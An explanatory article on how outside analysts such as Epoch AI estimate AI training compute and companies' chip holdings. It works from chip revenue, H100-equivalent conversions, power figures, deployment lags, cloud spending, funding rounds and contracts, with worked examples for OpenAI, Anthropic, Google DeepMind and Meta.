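# How outsiders estimate AI training runs from chip purchases, data centers, power and money

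## Training runs, computing capacity and the units used to measure them

The training compute of an AI model is the amount of arithmetic performed in the run that produces it. The companies that build the largest models seldom publish this figure, so outside analysts estimate it from physical and financial evidence such as chip orders, cloud contracts, building permits, grid connections, satellite images of construction sites and company accounts.

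Outsiders estimate training compute because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, calls compute a useful proxy for capability, since models trained with more of it tend to score higher on standard tests. European Union lawmakers rely on the same link in the AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

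### What developers do with their chips

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, the program predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and code, and after each batch of predictions the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. In post-training, developers fit the model to examples of good answers and put it through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to success. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind. The final training run is the run, or runs, that directly produce a released model, and "training compute" normally means only the compute used in that final run.

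A model's final training run uses only part of a developer's computing capacity. Before a developer commits months of chip time to a large run, its researchers train many smaller models to find out which recipe works. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that the team wants to "be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing" before the large spend. Some runs fail, and the developer abandons them. Developers also use chips for inference, which is running a finished model to answer customers' requests, and this takes more chips as the model becomes more popular.

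Inference, experiments and final training runs compete for the same hardware. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 the R&D share was higher, but most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. A final run may therefore use a fairly small share of a company's computing capacity.

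Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI's spending on research compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who tracked only the spending would have wrongly concluded that the final run used more compute.

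### Why the figures disappeared

Developers used to publish how much compute they used to train their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists it in an appendix, at about 3 × 10²³ operations. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders cannot easily separate them, because a rival who knows the compute can infer something about the training method and the budget.

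Some developers continued to disclose details of their training runs. When Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it took one figure, for Inflection-2, from the developer's announcement. For several others, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it could calculate the compute from the size of the model and of its training data. For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a number of others, it had so little information that it estimated the compute from test scores.

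### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the method, counts as two FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design nearly all language models now follow, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, three million times as much. News stories often confuse FLOP, a total number of operations, with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second.

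Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them all into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (numbers stored in eight binary digits), and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides every other chip's 8-bit peak by that figure. One of Nvidia's later GB200 chips equals 2.53 H100e. Chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100e worldwide by late 2025. Developers do much of their training in 16-bit arithmetic, where an H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, so a count of H100e does not directly measure training speed.

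Chips never reach their peak speed on real workloads because they wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed they deliver is called their utilization, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of 100,000 chips does as much work as 40,000 chips running at peak speed.

People quote power at several levels without saying which. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Adding its share of the server's processors, fans and memory brings that to 1,275 watts. Network switches, storage and other equipment add about 14 percent more, for a total of about 1,450 watts. This total is IT power, the peak draw of all the computing equipment. Facility power is the peak draw of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts it at typically 1.3 times IT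 power, or nearly 1,900 watts per H100. A site with a gigawatt of facility power draws as much electricity as about a million American homes.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. A site where all the power went to IT equipment would have a PUE of 1. Epoch AI assumes 1.08 for 2025 when it estimates the power draw of a training run, but allows anything from 1.1 to 1.7 when it considers whether a company's stated gigawatts might be facility power. The gap probably arises partly because the 1.08 comes from Google's efficiency disclosures, which are annual averages, whereas a site's peak power has to cover the hottest afternoon.

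Confusing these levels can cause large errors in cost estimates. Epoch AI estimates that a big AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The total cost is the same in both cases, because dividing $44 billion by 1.14 for the other computing equipment and by 1.3 for cooling and losses gives just under $30 billion.

### From money to capability

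Developers spend money on chips, which need buildings and electricity. The buildings and electricity leave the most public evidence, because a gigawatt site requires permits, a power supply and a great deal of visible cooling equipment. Together the chips provide a computing capacity, and the developer uses some part of it for one training run lasting some number of weeks. Analysts calculate the run's FLOP from that share of capacity and the run's length, allowing for utilization. The FLOP count affects the model's capability, in a relationship that researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws and that shifts as better methods let a developer get more from the same compute.

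An analyst can start at whichever step in the chain the evidence allows. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, so an analyst can start from power and use spending as a check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 based on power, and 1.64 million based on reported cloud spending. For the end of 2024 the two estimates are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

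The company that owns a data center is not always the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rents out part of its own to competitors, including Anthropic. Outsiders can find a data center in satellite images, but they need a contract or a filing to learn whose models run there.

Errors compound because every step multiplies by a factor that nobody knows exactly. Suppose each of four steps could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If all four are off by that much in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the typical combined error is closer to 1.5², or 2.25. Real cases fall somewhere between, since one mistake, such as treating facility power as IT power, can affect several steps.

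Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity fairly closely. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, less than 30 percent either way. It is much harder to estimate how much of that capacity went to a particular training run, and for how long. Epoch AI therefore grades its figures for individual models. A "confident" estimate has a 90 percent probability of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. Its methods guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the duration and hardware come from secondhand reporting. Taken literally, the top of that range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI's list of the largest models rates the same GPT-4 figure one grade better, as "low-precision", so the grades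 themselves involve some judgment.

### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI, founded in 2021, does most of the public work. It publishes free databases of more than 3,200 AI models, of large computing clusters, of data centers, and of chip sales, owners and users. It also publishes its methods and much of its code, so readers can usually find the assumption behind a number they doubt. According to its *Funders* page, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given about $48 million since 2022, the great majority of the listed donations, including $22.7 million in October 2026 and $2.74 million in March 2026 for the data center tracker.

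Epoch AI also does paid work for investment firms and for organizations it studies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. It requires full editorial control over what it publishes. These financial ties are public, and they would not push its compute estimates in any obvious direction.

SemiAnalysis is a commercial research firm that covers the chip and data center industries. Its newsletter has more than 318,000 subscribers, and it sells detailed data to large cloud companies, chip suppliers and institutional investors. One product tracks over 6,500 data center structures, with the power draw of each and the end customer for each megawatt. Another, the *Accelerator & HBM Model*, follows AI chips and their memory from the factory to more than 60 buyers. SemiAnalysis sends people to factories and conferences and probably has information that Epoch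 AI cannot get, but outsiders mostly see its conclusions without the calculations behind them.

Individual analysts also post estimates on online forums, generally for free. They tend to be the quickest to publish and the most willing to estimate models that nobody else will. They work from chip specifications, executives' remarks in interviews, and figures from larger organizations. Epoch AI in turn uses press reports and third-party estimates when it has nothing better. Several estimates may therefore agree because they all rely on the same source, such as a leaked memo.

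### How fast training runs have grown

*Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026, last updated in November) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, meaning the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four- to sixfold. This means compute doubled every 5.2 months and grew about 10,000-fold over the period. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data starting in 2018, found slower growth of 4.2 times a year and split it into three sources. Each year, chips got about 1.4 times faster, developers used about 1.7 times as many of them, and runs lasted about 1.5 times as long.

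Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of the computing power used in frontier training runs. Frontier runs can stay on their trend only by lasting longer or using a larger share of the world's chips, and both have limits.

The newest public figure for a very large training run is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI said the run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The text of PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) mistakenly called the chips "server racks". Each of those racks holds 72 GPUs, so taking that literally would overstate the size of the cluster by a factor of 72.

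OpenAI gave no FLOP figure. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), repeats one from The New York Times of nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10²⁷, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for GPT-1 in 2018. The number is secondhand but consistent with the hardware. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 GB200 chips would need about two months to do that much arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, or nearly four in 16-bit. The reported figure is about double the 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists as the largest known run.

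Whether Astra is on the fivefold trend depends on the starting point. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵. Growth to Astra is under twofold a year from Grok-3 and about sixfold a year from GPT-4.5. Neither rate deserves much weight, because the GPT-4.5 estimate has low precision and a rival may well have done a larger run than Astra without disclosing it. Epoch AI fits its trend to the top five models at each date, which makes the trend less sensitive to a jump by any one company.

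## Chip sales and who receives the chips

A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and most of them report their revenue every quarter. Outsiders can therefore estimate the world's computing capacity by dividing each designer's AI chip revenue by the price of a chip, then multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon (a smaller Chinese designer). Most of its 90 percent intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

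### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. Its accounts list data center revenue separately from sales of gaming and car chips, and split it into networking and "compute", meaning chips and servers. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI uses compute revenue to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold. According to its *Methodology* for the sales data, it subtracts 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip generations using executives' comments to investors, and divides each generation's revenue by an average price.

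Nvidia does not publish prices, and large customers pay less than small ones. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes prices of $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and its close successor, the H200, both from the Hopper generation, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, from the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue comes from other components. If the assumed price is 10 percent too high, dividing revenue by it gives a chip count about 9 percent too low.

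In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures that can be used to check this method. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, and 6 million Blackwells. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the usual count is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. The Blackwell figure is about 15 percent low, and the missing 460,000 chips amount to about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, as much as Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

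Google's chips need an extra step. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys the finished product from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the detailed engineering and the manufacturing orders. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2025. Its executives said custom processors made up about 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, and analysts attribute roughly $12 billion of it to Google. To get a price, Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

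price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

If a chip costs $5,000 to make and is sold at a 60 percent margin, Google pays $12,500 for it. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price of the TPUv7, the newest model in 2025, is $12,000. One semiconductor research firm estimates $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50 percent more chips. The mix of cheap and expensive models in each quarter is also uncertain, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with industry experts to estimate it.

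Amazon makes its Trainium chips for its own data centers, so outsiders can't estimate the number of chips from sales revenue. In January 2026 Epoch AI started instead from two data center campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic. It estimated that they held about a million Trainium2 chips, guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips that was, and first published a total of 2.5 million. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's number. The campuses probably held a larger share of Amazon's chips than Epoch AI had guessed, and it now relies on Amazon's number.

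The Chinese figures come mostly from analysts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. The database leaves out several smaller chip programs, such as Microsoft's and Meta's. Epoch AI thinks these add up to less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

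### The world total and its growth

Chip designers together had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, up from about 16 million three months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total roughly tripled during the year. It includes chips that owners have since retired, but this probably makes little difference because most of the chips are so recent.

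The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in volume. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

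Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This differs from the other growth rate, but the two are compatible because the stock includes the surge of 2023.

More recently, in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the stock's growth at 2.6-fold over a year. Applying that to the 20 million gives roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Sales give a similar total. If the stock tripled in 2025, buyers bought about 13 million H100e that year, and 2.5 times as much in 2026 would bring the total to a little over 50 million. Both totals are extrapolations, since nobody has counted those chips yet.

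### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data starts from what Nvidia tells investors about its customers. The largest are the "hyperscalers", the companies with the biggest data center fleets (here Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Nvidia reports their combined share of its data center revenue, but changes which companies it counts from quarter to quarter. In mid-2025 it said "large cloud service providers", a group that excludes Meta, accounted for about 50 percent. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it said "hyperscalers", now including Meta, accounted for slightly over 50 percent. The big buyers' share had therefore fallen, since the second figure is only slightly higher despite adding Meta.

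Company filings are of limited help in working out who ends up with the chips. Companies often disclose that a customer accounts for more than 10 percent of revenue, but they usually don't name it, and Nvidia's large direct customers include server makers such as Foxconn and Dell, which pass the chips on. Nvidia did write in a recent annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia did not say what percentage of its revenue this was.

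To split the hyperscalers' half, Epoch AI takes shares published by financial analysts and checks them against each company's capital spending. Analysts attributed about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Meta. Epoch AI raised this to about 13 percent, because with a fixed share Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in 2025, when Meta was spending far more on AI. Epoch AI assigns 21 percent to Microsoft, about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8 percent to Oracle.

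A hyperscaler's share of chip revenue slightly understates its share of chips, because hyperscalers get a discount. If hyperscalers buy a fraction *h* of all chips and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. If they buy half the chips at a 10 percent discount, they get 0.95 ÷ 0.9 times as many chips per dollar, or about 6 percent more.

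Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Together, the five owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 850,000. Epoch AI could check that estimate against CoreWeave's published revenue. Renting out the estimated fleet at typical prices would have brought in $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

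Smuggled chips are the largest known error in the ownership figures. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia's official sales there since 2022 total only about 400,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. The world total already includes these chips because Nvidia recorded their sale, usually to a server assembler or a small Asian cloud company, but the ownership figures assign them to the wrong owner.

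For the fifteen months to June 2025, Chinese trade records show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that this discrepancy fits known smuggling cases but does not prove smuggling.

### Sold chips and running chips

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet, and the time between its sale and its operation in a data center is called the deployment lag. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers a chip, often to a company that builds it into a server. The server then goes to a data center with space and power for it, where technicians install and test it. CoreWeave said in early 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was deploying chips within weeks. Other buyers waited longer. In early 2025 many GB200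 racks overheated, and some cloud companies could not use them for months after delivery.

Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the most likely value, and says that detailed evidence is lacking. To apply it, analysts take the number of chips sold by an earlier date and treat those as the chips running now. If the stock of sold chips grows by a factor *g* each year and the lag is *L* years, the share in operation is

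operating share = *g*^(−*L*)

If the total number of chips sold triples every year, 87 percent of them are operating when the lag between sale and operation is half a quarter, 76 percent when it is one quarter and 58 percent when it is two. If the total were not growing, the lag would make no difference. Using the actual sales history, Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating worldwide assuming a one-quarter lag, or 12 million assuming two quarters.

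Applying a single lag to every chip can bias the estimate. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year while the rest start work at once. Suppose sales have taken the stock from 1 million to 3 million over that year. The running chips are the third of the 3 million that started at once and the two-thirds of the original 1 million that have since left storage, for a total of 1.67 million. An analyst who applied the typical lag of one year to every chip would estimate only 1 million.

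### Google DeepMind's share of Google's fleet

Outsiders also have to divide a parent company's chips between its AI lab and its other activities. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, about 1.23 million H100e from Nvidia and 3.73 million in TPUs, with a combined central estimate of 4.98 million. After allowing for the deployment lag, it estimates that 69% of these, or 3.42 million, were in operation. That share is lower than the world average because Google's fleet grew faster, to more than three and a half times its size a year earlier. Each number is the middle of a simulated range, so they do not add or multiply exactly.

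DeepMind's part of that comes from one fact and two guesses. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. DeepMind's models use some of the cloud half, because business customers reach Gemini, its main model family, through Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses 35 percent. DeepMind also shares the other half with Google's search, advertising and other products, and there the guess is 57 percent. So DeepMind's share is

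0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

and 46 percent of 3.42 million gives 1.58 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

Some evidence supports the guesses. Anthropic sold more to businesses than Google did and likely had under 1 million H100e for all its customers, so enterprise use of Gemini probably took less than 1 million. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, which is about 90 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also pays less for its chips than OpenAI pays to rent chips, so a research fleet of about 1 million H100e is plausible.

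SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at roughly 40 percent of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because it would leave only 10 percent of the total for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else outside the cloud business. Google may have measured its split in dollars or megawatts rather than computing power, but it did not say.

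The two guesses account for nearly all the uncertainty. With the operating fleet held at 3.42 million, the result is 1.03 million if both guesses are at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges (20 and 40 percent) and 2.43 million if both are at the top (61 and 81 percent). That range covers almost the whole published interval, so a perfect count of Google's chips would barely narrow it.

### Meta's AI lab and its recommender systems

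The same problem arises with Meta in a simpler form. Meta Superintelligence Labs does the company's frontier AI work, but Meta also runs large recommender models that select the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These models support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them a lot of chips. Epoch AI guesses that the lab got 33 to 80 percent of Meta's operating compute in 2025, and calls the range "vibe-sy".

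| End of 2025, central estimates in H100e | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips the parent owned | 1.23 million | 1.84 million |
| Other chips the parent owned | 3.73 million (TPU) | 0.46 million (AMD) |
| Total owned | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| Share in operation | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Operating fleet | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
| Lab's share (guessed) | 46% | 52% |
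| Rented from other companies | none counted | 0.09 million |
| Lab's compute | 1.58 million | 1.00 million |
| 90 percent interval | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.61–1.64 million |

The evidence suggests that about half of Meta's compute goes to its AI lab. Industry commentators said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. At the end of 2024, Meta also had a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said was for frontier models. That was roughly 15 percent of its compute, which gives a rough lower limit on the lab's share that year.

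In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, including recommenders, rather than generative AI. This is Meta's most direct statement on the split, but it doesn't show which side got most of the AI money, because core spending also includes ordinary servers and buildings. Suppose 70 percent of the total went to AI and 51 percent went to the core business. If all non-AI spending counted as core, it would take up 30 of those 51 points, leaving 21 for recommenders and 49 for generative AI. Generative AI would then get 70 percent of the AI money.

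### Orders, letters of intent and deliveries

Companies announce chip orders long before the chips exist, and the announced amounts are often much larger than anything yet delivered. Some are firm purchase orders, and others are letters of intent, which state a plan that both sides can usually change. Chip designers book revenue only on delivery, so neither kind counts toward sales totals before then.

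Large chip orders do not always arrive in full or on time. In January 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, and the overheating problem led buyers to cancel or delay some of them. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI points out that the chips should cost about half that. By March 2026 Epoch estimated that the site held about 510,000 H100e, equivalent to roughly 200,000 GB200s, so about half the chips had arrived.

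Amazon came closer to its target of having Anthropic use a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 714,000 were running at the main campus in Indiana. Its estimate rises to just over a million with a second campus in Mississippi, which Amazon has not confirmed as part of the project.

Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, the first large sales of TPUs to anyone but Google. Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom delivered few or none in 2025, because its executives mentioned the orders in December but not shipments. In March 2026 Broadcom's chief executive said the company was "off to a very good start" on 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic that year. At about 1,700 watts per chip, a gigawatt is enough for nearly 600,000 TPUs.

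Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Their combined capacity was 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's and more than half of all the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. The shipment figure covers all buyers, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many of the chips went to Anthropic.

OpenAI agreed in late 2025 to use AMD's chips, and has also made deals for Trainium and for its own chip, which Broadcom is developing. Epoch AI assumes that none of these reached a significant scale in 2025.

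In April 2026 Anthropic signed further agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts over a number of years, with a target of 1 gigawatt of Trainium in 2026. Amazon was already expanding the Indiana campus, which grew by about 200,000 H100 equivalents in the first half of the year. That growth would draw about 265 megawatts at the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for Trainium2, or roughly a quarter of the 2026 target.

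## Cloud contracts, funding rounds and company filings

A list of chip owners leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. Outsiders can estimate a renter's computing capacity by dividing its yearly cloud bill by the cost of renting one chip for a year. Most of the spending figures come from reporters, but since 2026 some have come from the documents that AI companies must publish before they sell shares to the public.

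### From a year's spending to chips at year-end

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2024 total by the price of renting one chip for a year would give the average number of chips Anthropic rented that year. By December it had more than that, because its spending was rising fast. Analysts therefore convert annual totals into a run rate, the amount a company would spend in a year at its current pace.

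If a company spends *S* in a year, and its spending grows smoothly by a factor *g* annually, its run rate at the end of that year is

run rate = *S* × ln(*g*) ÷ (1 − 1/*g*)

Anthropic's spending grew 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, which implies a run rate of about $4 billion at the end of 2024. Epoch AI uses $3.58 billion because it thinks spending probably grew faster during 2025 than the two annual totals suggest, which would mean Anthropic started that year from a lower level.

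The next step is to divide by the price of an H100e-hour (one H100 equivalent rented for one hour) and by the 8,760 hours in a year. Epoch AI's central price for Anthropic in 2024 is $1.95:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90 percent interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Dividing the $2.5 billion instead of the run rate would give 146,000, about 30 percent too low.

The price is also uncertain. One-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, since it signed multi-year contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, but its bill may also have included costs other than chips. Epoch AI uses a range of $1.50 to $2.50. That range alone produces estimates from about 160,000 to 270,000, and the uncertainty in the run rate changes the estimate by nearly as much.

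Rental prices also change quickly. By August 2025 a GB200, which is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, cost $3.30 an hour on a long contract, or $1.30 per H100-equivalent hour. An estimate still based on $2 would have undercounted the chips by 35 percent. In 2026 supply tightened and prices rose by about 30 percent.

Two companies' compute bills may not cover the same things. Cloud companies sell access to Claude and ChatGPT models to their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips behind those sales and books all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI thinks this difference affects its estimates by 10 to 25 percent.

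Accounting can also hide spending. OpenAI's 2024 figures included $1 billion for research compute, one year's share of a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If the period was three years, the total was $3 billion.

### What a funding round can bound

For a young company that publishes nothing about its compute, the amount it has raised may be the only number available. At $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so at the H100's peak 8-bit speed and 40 percent utilization the money buys

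5 × 10⁸ × 3,600 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

In 16-bit arithmetic, a billion dollars buys half as much, about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-6 Astra reportedly took just under 10²⁷, so a company could pay for a run of roughly that size if it spent the whole billion on it.

No company spends all the money it raises on one training run, because it also has to pay for staff, data and experiments. Much of the money may also be unspent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Converting the $141 billion into FLOP would give 2 × 10²⁹, about 200 times the figure reported for Astra.

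The announced size of a funding round can also exceed the new cash it brings in. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Anthropic's $65 billion Series H round included $15 billion that investors had already committed. In a separate deal, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to inter.capital.

The money a company has raised strictly limits its compute spending only if it has few customers and little credit. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Its compute bills for 2025 and the first half of 2026 totaled nearly $16 billion, more than the $10 billion difference between what it had raised and what it still held, so customers must have paid for much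 of that compute.

Lenders can also pay for chips and data centers. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which banks and funds do this for Anthropic, which repays them over many years. Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk. Broadcom is backing one chip deal worth $63 billion, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

An upper limit should also rest on generous assumptions, or a real run could exceed it. At $1.30 per chip-hour and 50 percent utilization, $1 billion buys 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, nearly twice the first figure.

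A rough upper limit is most useful when the unknown quantity is small. Epoch AI wanted to know how much compute xAI, now SpaceXAI, rented beyond its own Colossus data centers in Memphis. SpaceX, the parent company, disclosed that its AI division spent $1.176 billion on research and development in 2024. That figure included staff, data and work on the social network X, so xAI's cloud bill was probably lower.

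In 2025 the division's spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.8 billion, an unknown part of which went to equipment. Epoch AI concluded that xAI was renting $1 billion to $2 billion of compute a year, and almost certainly less than $3 billion. At $2 per H100e-hour, $1 billion to $2 billion would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e for a year. xAI's own sites held at least 554,000 at the end of 2025, so a more precise rental estimate would have changed the total very little.

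### How to read a contract

Companies announce cloud contracts by their total value, which is a poor guide to the chips in use on a given day. An analyst divides the total by the contract's length to get a yearly rate, then finds out when service starts and how long it takes to reach full scale (the ramp). The analyst also has to separate the customer's required spending from optional purchases.

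In late 2025 Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion through the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Meta paid about $1.34 per H100e-hour. At that price, the full $2.3 billion a year would rent nearly 200,000 H100e. CoreWeave's chief executive said only that the capacity would come online "in 2026".

Outsiders could use CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 to estimate how far Meta's contract had ramped up. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45 and 20 percent of the company's $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer accounted for more than 10 percent. Meta therefore paid at most $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full rate. That would pay for at most 68,000 H100e. Counting the whole contract from the day it was announced would have given an estimate at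 least three times too high.

Meta had also signed deals with Google, Oracle and Nebius, a smaller cloud company. Meta's reported contracts would add up to $7 billion or $8 billion a year at full scale, but Epoch AI gives a 25 percent chance that none of the capacity was running at the end of 2025. Meta's own accounts give a much looser upper limit of about $30 billion in commitments for 2026 that it could not cancel, which include many things besides cloud compute.

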